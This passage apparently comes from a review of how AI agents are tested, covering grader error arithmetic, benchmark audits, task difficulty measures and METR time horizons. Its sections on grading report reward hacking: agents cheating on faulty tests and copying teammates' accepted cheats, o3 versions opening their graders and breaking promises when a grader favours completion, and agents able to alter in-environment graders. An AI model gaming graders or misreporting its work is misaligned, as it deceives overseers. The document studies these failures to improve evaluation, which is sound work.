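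The disagreement matters more when an agent fails than when it succeeds. An agent that completes an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people must have worked out the rules and the goal, then planned well enough to use them. GPT-6 Astra did this on 96 per cent of levels with the adapter, so for games of this kind it has all the abilities that the foundation wanted to test, however one classifies them. A score of 0.5 per cent, like those in March 2026, could have come from a failure in any one of these abilities.

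To find out whether an agent failed to work out the goal or failed to reach it, a tester can change the message, as in the experiments on planning and software. Half of the attempts could use the present instruction, and the other half could add a sentence that states the winning condition, such as "move every red block into the box". If the agent does equally well with both, working out the goal was not its problem. If it succeeds only with the added sentence, it can reach the goal but can't work out what it is. None of the comparisons described here did this, so the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 don't show how well those models would have played if someone had told them the goal.

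## How success is judged, and how judging fails

An agent can understand and complete its task but still get a failing score, because the grader can be wrong. The success predicate Ψ is correct for every run by definition, but in practice a tester has to replace it with a program or a person. This grader has access to only part of what happened and may apply the wrong criteria.

### The final state, the run or the internals

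| What the grader examines | What this reveals | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Whether the agent left the environment as the task requires | How the agent got there, and anything that left no trace |
| Run | The order of actions, broken rules, what the agent told a user | Takes longer to check, and the agent's own messages may be false |
| Internals | What the controller stores and computes | Needs access to the system and a way to interpret what is there |

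Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The agent can say it has cancelled the booking without doing so, and only the airline's database shows whether it did. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes graders automatically, and these graders rely on the database whenever they can for this reason. But the airline may also require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a refund. The database looks the same whether or not the agent asked, so the grader has to read the messages to check.

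Russell and Norvig recommend scoring the states of the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by deluding itself. A tester can still score the wrong thing about the environment. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in eight hours. It can maximize its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back on it and cleaning it again. They would instead give it a point for each clean square at each time step, since the owner wants a clean floor.

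Goodwin used the umbrella task described earlier to replace a question about what the agent believes with one about what it does. Goodwin took this approach from behavioural psychologists to avoid inferring an agent's beliefs, intentions or motives.

But the new task isn't equivalent to the old one. An agent that always opens its umbrella passes on every rainy day, so the tester needs dry days too. An agent that decides by flipping a coin has about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten days in a row. An agent that knows it is raining but can't work the umbrella's catch fails, although it could do the original task. An agent that copies passers-by may be right every day without detecting rain.

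A tester has to look inside an agent to find out how it decides. Bieger and colleagues consider this useful for finding faults and assessing understanding, but they usually prefer tests of outward behaviour for comparing different systems, such as people and machines. In a language model, testers can examine the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitor of this kind that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The model's actions alone would not have shown this. But someone had to decide which activations count as awareness of a grader, and Goodwin wanted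 to avoid this kind of inference.

### The arithmetic of grading errors

A grader approximates Ψ and can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a run that the grader accepts although Ψ(r) = 0. A false failure is a run that it rejects although Ψ(r) = 1. Let s be the agent's true success rate, a the share of unsuccessful runs that the grader passes, and b the share of successful runs that it fails. The measured success rate is then

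m = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

For example, suppose a is 10 per cent and b is 20 per cent:

| True success rate | Correct passes | False passes | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| 60% | 48% | 4% | 52% |
| 90% | 72% | 1% | 73% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

If a grader wrongly passes a fraction a = 0.1 of failed attempts and wrongly fails a fraction b = 0.2 of successful ones, it overstates the success rate of agents whose true rate is below a/(a + b), or one third, and understates it for agents above that. It also multiplies the differences between agents by 1 − a − b, or 0.7, so a true gap of 30 points between 60 and 90 per cent becomes a measured gap of 21. If a and b added up to 1, every agent would get the same score.

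A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true success rate from

s = (m − a)/(1 − a − b).

The formula correctly converts a measured 52 per cent to 60 per cent. If the tester wrongly believes that b is 10 per cent, the formula gives 52.5 per cent instead.

False passes matter more when an agent can retry until the grader accepts something. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent will almost always pass eventually, but a third of its passes (8 out of every 24) are false, however many attempts it makes.

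Published error rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve audited 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified. The audit compared a language model's verdicts on attempts by ten model configurations with those of the benchmark's tests, and found 8.5 per cent false passes and 24 per cent false failures. VentureBeat's wording suggests that these are a, the share of incorrect attempts that pass, and b, the share of correct attempts that fail, but they seem to be shares of all attempts. If so, the measured success rate was 15.5 points below the true one. If the true rate was 60 per cent, b was 0.24/0.6, or 40 per cent, and a was 0.085/0.4, or about 21 per cent. For another benchmark, DeepSWE, the audit found only 0.3 per cent false passes and 1.1 per cent false failures. The language model may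 also have made mistakes, which would affect all of these figures.

### An agent that passes by doing nothing

In the formula, a and b are the same for every agent, but in practice they may differ. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state is then an unchanged database, which is also the result if the agent does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that gave only empty responses passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent.

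If success requires recognizing that a request breaks the rules, the empty agent, which does nothing, never succeeds, and its score of 38 per cent is its false-pass rate. The same false-pass rate would give the GPT-4o agent a negative success rate, so the GPT-4o agent's rate must be lower. It is lower because an agent that tries to help can fail by changing the wrong booking, which the empty agent never does.

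Zhu, Jin and colleagues say that a test has outcome validity if the grader passes a run exactly when the agent has done the task. It has task validity if an agent can do the task exactly when it has the ability the tester wants to measure. Outcome validity therefore depends on how well the grader matches Ψ, and task validity on how well Ψ matches the ability. They treat the airline case as a failure of task validity, because leaving a database alone takes no knowledge of ticket rules.

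They turned these requirements into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100 per cent without completing any task. KernelBench overstated how often agents wrote correct code by 31 percentage points, because its randomly generated inputs didn't test the code thoroughly enough.

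### Audits of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains many errors of both kinds, although human reviewers chose its 500 tasks partly to avoid them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Those 82 tasks alone are 16 per cent of the benchmark, but the 59.4 per cent rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks because OpenAI picked ones that a model often failed.

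In one flawed task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". This name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the issue describes only one.

Tests like these can favour models trained on the project's later code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the audit. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. An equally skilled programmer who had not seen that version would probably have failed.

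In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two language models whether the tests for each of the benchmark's 500 tasks would reject any reasonable correct repair. They flagged the 117 tasks (23 per cent) for which both models answered yes. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the others.

Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests for those tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches (proposed code changes) that had failed. Of these, 61 per cent passed the looser tests, enough to add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each submission. Some of these patches may be wrong, since 29 per cent of failed patches also passed when the model loosened the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged.

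The judges in this audit also make errors. On tasks with known answers, the two judges together flagged 89 per cent of those with overly strict tests and 4 per cent of the sound ones. Correcting for these errors hardly changes the estimate of 23 per cent. However, nearly every leading agent had solved the sound tasks used in this check, so the judges may wrongly flag a larger share of sound tasks elsewhere. If they wrongly flag 10 per cent, the upper end of the reported range, the corrected estimate is about 17 per cent.

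Weak tests can let incorrect solutions pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78 per cent of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the best agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

The figure of 19.78 per cent is a share of the passing patches, not of the wrong ones. For the best agent, the new tests exposed false passes on 16.6 per cent of all tasks. The original tests had failed this agent on another 21.2 per cent, so by these figures at most 37.8 per cent of its patches were wrong. If the new tests were right, the original tests passed at least 44 per cent (16.6/37.8) of its wrong patches.

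Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel in the total score. If the original tests had also wrongly failed the best agent on 45 tasks, which is within Aggarwal and Hu's range, its true success rate would be 62.2 + 9 = 71.2 per cent, less than 8 points below its official score. But the tests would have given the wrong verdict on 25.6 per cent of the tasks. This example combines two audits that may have covered different submissions, so it shows only that a total can be fairly accurate even when many verdicts are wrong.

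It can also be unclear which verdict is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an audit of 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference repair. The auditors judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. If the issue doesn't determine what the software should do in such a case, Ψ is undefined there, and a better grader won't help.

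OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' score had reached 80.3 per cent, so if only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points must come from broken ones. The models may have passed these because the tests were too weak, or by guessing an unstated requirement.

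### A measure that the agent cannot see

Testers can look for a faulty reward by keeping a second score that the agent never receives. In AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid environments that DeepMind released in 2017, researchers judged the agent by a hidden performance measure, separate from the reward it learned from.

Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner shows how the two can differ. Suppose it needs an hour to clean the floor and can dump the dirt instantly:

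| Policy for eight hours | Reward: loads of dirt picked up | Hidden measure: hours with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 1 | 7 |
| Clean, dump the dirt and repeat | 8 | 0 |

A hidden measure helps only when the two measures disagree. If the cleaner can't dump dirt, the same behaviour is best by both, so a tester can't tell which one the cleaner would follow if they disagreed.

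Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed this problem by changing what language models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. According to one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If R is how often a copy uses a particular style, the researchers compare

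R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for).

A positive difference means the model tends to side with the grader. The prompt did not state the preferences, because a capable model might have recognized the test and done what it thought the evaluators wanted.

The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

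Højmark and colleagues then examined versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. How they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

One experiment concerned honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about which mattered more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

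| Stage of training | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two columns together show that the late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed about the grader. A tester who saw only the results with a grader that rewards honesty, where broken promises fell from 24 to 9 per cent, would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

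The increase was small and the evidence mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that developers normally give a model before release, so a released model might behave differently.

### When other agents can see the verdict

A grader's verdict can affect later agents if they see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed had almost always cheated.

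When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The label seems to have worked as a task message that contradicted the written rule. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the check accepts any code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read this. Rejecting cheats only partly helped, because agents could still copy the method. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

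These results depend on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always carry over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2 per cent of the others, but none cheated on the second.

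Timing affected how well warnings worked. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had no labels, and 82 per cent cheated if it showed that the check had accepted the cheat. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this.

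### A grader inside the environment

A grader that runs on the computer where the agent works is part of the environment, like the agent's sensors and actuators, so the agent may be able to read or change the grader.

An agent that reads the grader learns more about the task than the tester meant to tell it. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 searched for or opened the grader in up to a third of attempts on some tests. They also cite a 2026 evaluation in which a newer OpenAI model tried to learn how its work would be scored.

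Dunne's construction, described earlier, turns a task into reaching an "accept" state. It works because the environment enters that state only after the agent has done the original task. If the agent can reach "accept" by changing the grader, a pass no longer shows that it did the original task.

A system under test can interfere with its own judging without any attempt to cheat. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment in automatic repair where the program under repair was an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The repaired interpreter helped judge its own tests, so a bad repair could also damage the judge. More recently, Zhang and colleagues report that several well-known benchmarks ran their official graders where agents could alter them, and that a submission could score 100 per cent without solving a task.

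A tester has to specify which variables the agent can change and which the grader reads. The variables in both groups should include the agent's work but nothing that determines how the grader judges it. One way to do this is to copy the finished work into a fresh environment and grade it there, with tests that the agent could neither read nor edit.

### Testing the grader

Testers can check a grader on runs whose correct verdict they already know. Zhang and colleagues check that the official grader accepts a reference solution, accepts some attempts and rejects others, and gives the same verdict each time it grades the same attempt. They also remove individual checks from the grader. If removing a check changes none of the verdicts on the sample attempts, those attempts can't show whether that check works.

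These precautions can keep testers from blaming an agent for the grader's mistakes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects, of which 24 caused false failures and 2 caused false passes. All but one of the defects were at first blamed on the model. Running the reference program through the grader exposed some of them, such as thresholds that no solution could reach. Another warning sign was that several separately written solutions agreed with each other but not with the grader, although they could all have shared a mistake.

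Testers can also make a mismatch between instruction and grader less likely from the start. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) bases both on the same independent material, such as the behaviour of an existing program, and compares the two in a final review. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent has no access to the final test data, a separate agent computes the score, and a third agent, checked against human judgment, examines each run for cheating.

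CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, provides more direct evidence that such precautions work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied their checklist to it and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Security experts confirmed the reduction.

Testers should report the grader's version and settings with every score. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that two configurations of the same answer-checking library disagreed on 49.9 per cent of cases. Acceptance rates for answers in scientific notation ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across checkers.

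Language models can also write graders, but these graders aren't reliable enough to use without checking. Zhang and colleagues measured how well their system's graders agreed with official verdicts that had passed their checks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.79 for customer-service tasks but only 0.47 for Terminal-Bench. In most of the errors, the grader failed an attempt that should have passed.

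Adding tests to a grader can only reduce the set of solutions that pass, so a change meant to reject more wrong solutions can also reject more correct ones. Removing tests carries the opposite risk. The SWE-ABS team strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and then checked all 500 tasks by hand. According to Wu and colleagues, the team had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference repair. A tester who changes a grader should therefore regrade known correct solutions as well as known wrong ones.

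## Comparing results from different task-environments

A correct grader measures how well an agent did one task in one environment. A strict comparison of two agents requires testing both in the same task-environment, but a chess program and a driving program can't do each other's tasks. Thórisson and colleagues call for a task theory that would let testers examine each system in its "natural habitat" and still compare the results.

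One proposal is to base a theory of task-environments on physics. An engineer can compare a crane that lifts steel with a pump that moves water because both jobs take energy and time, which can be measured in joules and seconds. It is less clear how far this approach extends. Moving a chess piece takes the same energy whether the move is good or bad, so a theory that covers chess also needs other measures.

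### Is a universal test impossible?

Thórisson and colleagues claim that no test could both suit every AI system and distinguish between any two of them. They don't prove this, and I think it is only partly true.

Suppose ten systems can all take the same tests, and any two of them differ on at least one test. A tester can pick two systems whose results so far are identical, add a test on which they differ, and repeat until no two systems match. Each new test splits at least one group of systems with identical results, so nine tests are always enough to tell all ten apart.

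However, no fixed set of tests can tell every possible system apart. A programmer can always copy an agent and change only what it does in a situation that none of the tests contains, so the original and the copy get the same results. The claim of impossibility therefore holds for a permanent test of all systems, but not for a test of a given list of existing ones.

Telling systems apart is also easier than ranking them. If one system is better at driving and another at chess, the tester has to decide how much each test counts before ranking them.

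*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes a test that suits very different subjects. The subject sees two panels of dots and has to choose the one with fewer. Researchers have studied this kind of judgment in dolphins, sea lions, pigeons, salamanders and people, and a fairly simple program can do the task perfectly. But adults who are allowed to count also find it easy, so researchers can't use the test to distinguish an adult from the program.

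Bieger and colleagues argue more cautiously that no single battery of tests can measure everything for all systems, but that a battery might be used to answer one question about one set of systems, as a standardized exam is.

### Properties, distances and transfer

To relate two task-environments, a tester needs numbers that describe them. Bieger and colleagues define a quantitative property as a function that takes a system and one or more task-environments and returns a number. If N is a list of such properties, the distance between task-environments X and Y is

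D(X, Y) = f(N(X), N(Y)),

where N(X) is the list of values for X, and f is any standard distance between two lists, such as the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose task X is to drive 8 metres, task Y is to drive 10 metres, and task Z is to drive 8 metres with a sensor that responds one second late. If the tester measures distance in metres and delay in seconds, Y is 2 away from X and Z is 1 away. If the tester measures delay in milliseconds instead, Z is 1,000 away. The definition does not specify which properties to include or how to weight them, and a task theory would have to do so.

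The formula for distance also leaves out the system being tested, although some properties depend on that system. For example, repainting every object in a room may greatly affect a robot that uses a camera, but not one that finds its way by touch.

Measures of transfer also depend on the system being tested. In the notation from the first section, P(Y, A, K(X, A, K₀, t₀:tₙ)) is the performance of system A on task Y after training on task X. Suppose a robot trains for 10 hours with a small car and then scores 0.9 with the car and 0.6 with a lorry. By one of Bieger and colleagues' measures, it loses 0.3 by training on the wrong task. It then practises with the lorry for 5 hours and reaches 0.85, while an identical robot that had only those 5 hours reaches 0.7. By another measure, the car training therefore improved its score by 0.15. But if 15 hours with the lorry alone would have led to 0.95,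 the robot should have skipped the car. A tester who reports transfer has to specify which of these comparisons they used.

Bieger and colleagues would like to plot performance on Y against the distance between X and Y to show how well a system generalizes. They acknowledge that measuring this distance requires a "yet-to-be-invented task theory".

An experiment on balancing a pole on a cart suggests that such a distance may be hard to find. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format of the Cart-Pole*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) trained five learners on this task. In the main condition, training lasted until they kept the pole up for an average of 195 steps over 100 attempts. The researchers then swapped the controls, so that the command for "left" pushed the cart to the right, and later swapped them back.

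The performance of all five collapsed after the first swap. Two learners based on Q-learning met the criterion faster after each change, while a policy-gradient learner and an actor-critic learner needed long retraining. The longer the actor-critic learner had practised with the swapped controls, the worse it did when the original ones returned. Eberding and colleagues conclude that only OpenNARS for Applications, a reasoning-based system, retained what it had learned at the start.

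The two versions of the task have the same masses, lengths and limits, and a policy for one works in the other if the agent swaps its two commands. Most physical measures would give a distance of zero between them, yet hardly any knowledge transferred. A small distance between two task-environments therefore doesn't show that a system's knowledge will carry over.

The learners also had different bodies. The Q-learner received the state sorted into 2,592 coarse categories, and OpenNARS received it sorted into 256. OpenNARS also had a third command, which applied no force. Since the body is part of the environment, the learners faced slightly different task-environments. Comparing each learner's results before and after the swap is therefore safer than comparing the learners with each other.

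### The share of action sequences that succeed

Thórisson and colleagues propose a measure of how easily an agent can fail a task. The tester divides the number of action sequences that solve the task by the total number of possible sequences. The result is the probability that an agent succeeds if it chooses every action at random. In the chain of 20 steps with two buttons, only one of the 1,048,576 sequences of 20 presses reaches the end.

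The share of an agent's options that succeed depends on how often the agent can act. In the car example, with the same car, road and goal, about 15 per cent of the options succeed if the agent picks one power and keeps it. If it picks a new power at random a thousand times a second, its average power is almost always close to 5 watts, so the car runs out of energy on the way and hardly any sequence succeeds.

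The share also doesn't reflect what an agent can learn from its mistakes. If an agent decides at random whether to press each switch for the 20 lamps described earlier, it is as likely to produce the secret pattern as to complete the chain with 20 random presses. But a systematic explorer needs at most 230 actions on the chain and may need 1,048,575 with the lamps, because on the chain the agent finds out about each mistake immediately.

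Hernández-Orallo instead defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find a policy that solves the task, including the steps spent trying and checking other policies. If we count actions rather than computational steps and use base 2, the chain has a difficulty of about 8 and the lamps have a difficulty of 20.

The search ends when it finds an acceptable policy, one whose result is within a tolerance the tester has set. Hernández-Orallo argues that difficulty has no meaning without a tolerance. Tolerances also help testers combine scores in different units. Averaging a sprint time and an exam mark is meaningless, but a tester can count how many of the two tests an agent passes, provided the pass marks are about equally hard to reach.

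For a robot arm, a tester can't list every action sequence. Some researchers therefore estimate difficulty from random policies. They give a neural network random weights, let it control the arm without any training, and record its total reward. One measure based on this method, policy information capacity (PIC), is

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ)],

where R is the total reward, Θ (theta) stands for the weights, E is the average over random weights, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. PIC is high if the weights largely determine the reward, and its users take this as a sign that the task is easy.

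*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested such measures on tasks whose order of difficulty was already known, using 10,000 random policies for each task. One task used an arm with a single rigid link, and another used an arm of the same total length with a joint in the middle section, which makes it harder to control. PIC rated the jointed arm as easier. A related measure, based on the chance of acting optimally, rated tasks with sparse rewards as easier than the same tasks with dense rewards. Unlike a random action sequence, a random policy always responds to the same observation in the same way, so these results don't directly refute the measure of Thórisson and colleagues. But they show that the behaviour of untrained agents can be a poor guide to how hard a task is to learn.

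### Do the shares multiply?

Counting all action sequences is feasible only for very small tasks. Thórisson and colleagues suggest that testers could calculate the shares for small tasks and combine them, because doing tasks one after another "multiplies the ratios".

Multiplying the chances works for a bicycle lock with three separate wheels. A random setting of one wheel is right one time in ten, so a random setting of all three is right one time in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

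It doesn't work when the first task changes the conditions for the second. Suppose a car has to make two journeys, and the agent chooses a slow, medium or fast speed for each. These use 3, 6 and 9 litres of fuel, and the slow speed always arrives too late. With a separate tank of 10 litres for each journey, two of the three speeds succeed. The share is 2/3 for each journey, and multiplying gives 4/9, or 44 per cent, for both. If the journeys share one tank, the true share depends on its size:

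| Shared tank | Pairs of speeds that succeed | True share | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 litres | None | 0% | 44% |
| 12 litres | Medium and medium | 11% | 44% |
| 15 litres | All but fast and fast, if neither is slow | 33% | 44% |
| 18 litres | Any pair without a slow journey | 44% | 44% |

With 10 litres, multiplying the two shares gives almost even odds for a task that no agent can do. The correct calculation multiplies the share of successes on the first journey by the share on the second among cases where the first succeeded. The simple product is right only if success on the first journey doesn't change the chances on the second. It can also be too low, because a car that is still moving when it reaches its first stop may need less fuel for the next journey. To combine tasks, a tester therefore needs to know the states in which each task can end, as well as its share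 of successes.

### What the programme built

Thorarensen and colleagues turned some of these ideas into FraMoTEC, a software framework for building task-environments from reusable parts such as objects, sensors, motors and goals. In their first experiments, a reinforcement learner had to move an object to a target. In a harder version, it also had to switch on a plotter, which locked the object in place. The learner practised from easier starting positions and then had 200 attempts at each version. The researchers also wrote a controller by hand for the plotter task, building in knowledge that the learner had to discover. This controller did much better than the learner and was more consistent, but it never improved.

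Another experiment used a simple controller that had to bring either 10 or 20 objects to their target values. The 20-object version took more time and energy, but less than twice as much. Thorarensen and colleagues suggest that the controller scales well, though they add that the result may partly reflect how well they designed the environment. For example, one object might keep moving while the controller pushes another. FraMoTEC could measure the effect of a change, but the theory could not yet predict how an added dimension or goal changes the minimum time and energy a task requires. They leave that question for later work.

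Belenchia (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, a master's thesis that Thórisson co-supervised, describes tasks with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Belenchia separates a task's intricacy, which depends only on the task-environment, from its difficulty, which also depends on what the controller understands. The thesis offers four measures of intricacy:

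- the smallest number of causal models that an agent needs in order to reach the goal, which Belenchia prefers
- the number, length and type of the causal chains that lead to a goal
- the size of the smallest tree of actions that solves the task
- the size of the solution space relative to the number of possible action sequences, an idea taken from Thórisson and colleagues

These measures can disagree. In one of Belenchia's examples, three switches control a light and 997 others do nothing. Belenchia says the useless switches don't change the intricacy of the task, which is true of the preferred measure. But suppose the three working switches are all off at first and must all be on, and the agent makes three random presses. The agent succeeds in 6 of 27 sequences, or 22 per cent, without the useless switches, but in only 6 in a billion with them. Belenchia also says that intricacy doesn't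 depend on the initial state, but admits that the size of the action tree does.

Belenchia expresses difficulty as the product of the task's intricacy and the controller's understanding. Difficulty is meant to fall as the controller learns parts of the task, and to reach zero when it can do the whole task repeatedly without error. Nobody can calculate this product yet, because Belenchia provides no scale for understanding.

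The thesis offers a better way to combine tasks than multiplication. A tester merges the two tasks' diagrams at the variables they share. The two car journeys then share a single fuel variable, with arrows from both, so the diagram shows that the journeys depend on each other. However, the larger diagram doesn't measure how hard the combined task is.

Belenchia proposed giving several learners two tasks with some causal relations in common and measuring what carried over, but did not run this experiment. The same work led to *Elements of Task Theory* (Belenchia, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) and *About the Intricacy of Tasks* (Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues, 2022). The latter leaves open how an agent's way of representing knowledge affects intricacy. Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues introduced the group's simulator in *SAGE* (2020) and later used it for the cart-pole experiment. Talevi's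 master's thesis (2023), from the same group, uses task theory as background for a definition of meaning.

The programme has produced definitions, software for building tests and some measurements of transfer. Its original aim was to use a score in one task-environment to predict performance in another, but none of these works provides a way to do that.

### Weighting every environment by its simplicity

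Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided the choice of tests by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

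In this definition the reward is part of the environment, and there is no separate task. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two environments. Their programs are almost equally long, so they have similar weights. An agent that always plays to win will do badly in one of them. The single scale makes all results comparable, but when an agent scores well in one environment and badly in another, testers need to know whether the rules or the goal made the difference, and they can't tell from the formula.

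No program can calculate K for every environment, so testers can only approximate Υ. Legg and Joel Veness did this with randomly generated environments. Thorarensen and colleagues object that such methods can't easily generate complex, structured environments and that people find the results hard to analyse.

The value of K also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language in which the shortest program is written. Suppose agent A gets the full reward in one environment and nothing in another, agent B does the opposite, and they are equal everywhere else. If the environment that suits A takes 10 bits and the one that suits B takes 11, A scores higher, because 1/1,024 is more than 1/2,048. A different language may reverse the two lengths and put B ahead. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but even a constant of 10 bits can change a weight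 by a factor of 1,024. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Without a reason to prefer one machine, researchers can't use Υ to decide which of two agents is more intelligent.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares tasks by how long they take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software. They timed skilled people on most of these and estimated the time for the rest. For each model, they then fitted the curve

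P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, and h and b are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

If h is 50 minutes and b is 0.86, for example, the model succeeds on about 80 per cent of 10-minute tasks and 20 per cent of tasks that take a person a little over four hours. Two models can be tested on different tasks and still get horizons that can be compared, as long as human time predicts success on both sets. In METR's collection, human time predicted success fairly well, explaining most of the variation in the models' average success from task to task.

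METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put it at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that rate, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of under three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 hours, already twice the horizon expected from the trend, to 98 hours.

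The interval is wide because the model failed too few of the tasks, even though METR had added longer ones in January 2026. The method's main practical problem is now a shortage of tasks that models fail. Testers need such tasks to measure a horizon, but timing one person on a 98-hour task takes more than two working weeks.

The human time assigned to a task also depends on who is timed. When METR compared people on issues from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A job that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could thus count as a task of 100 minutes to 6 hours if contractors were timed instead. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found much shorter ones for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, so a horizon measured on software is not a general measure of what a model can do.

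A more basic objection is that different tasks are hard for people and for machines. A person may take an hour to add a thousand numbers by hand, but a short program does it immediately. The time a task takes people is useful for comparing language models because it happens to predict their successes, and testers have to check that it still does for each new kind of task or system.

### Rating the demands of each item

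One number per task can't show why an agent failed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) rates about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, which cover demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o assigned the levels, which start at 0 and go up to 5 or more, by following written descriptions of each level. The paper also records how hard each answer was to guess, which is close to the share of random successes.

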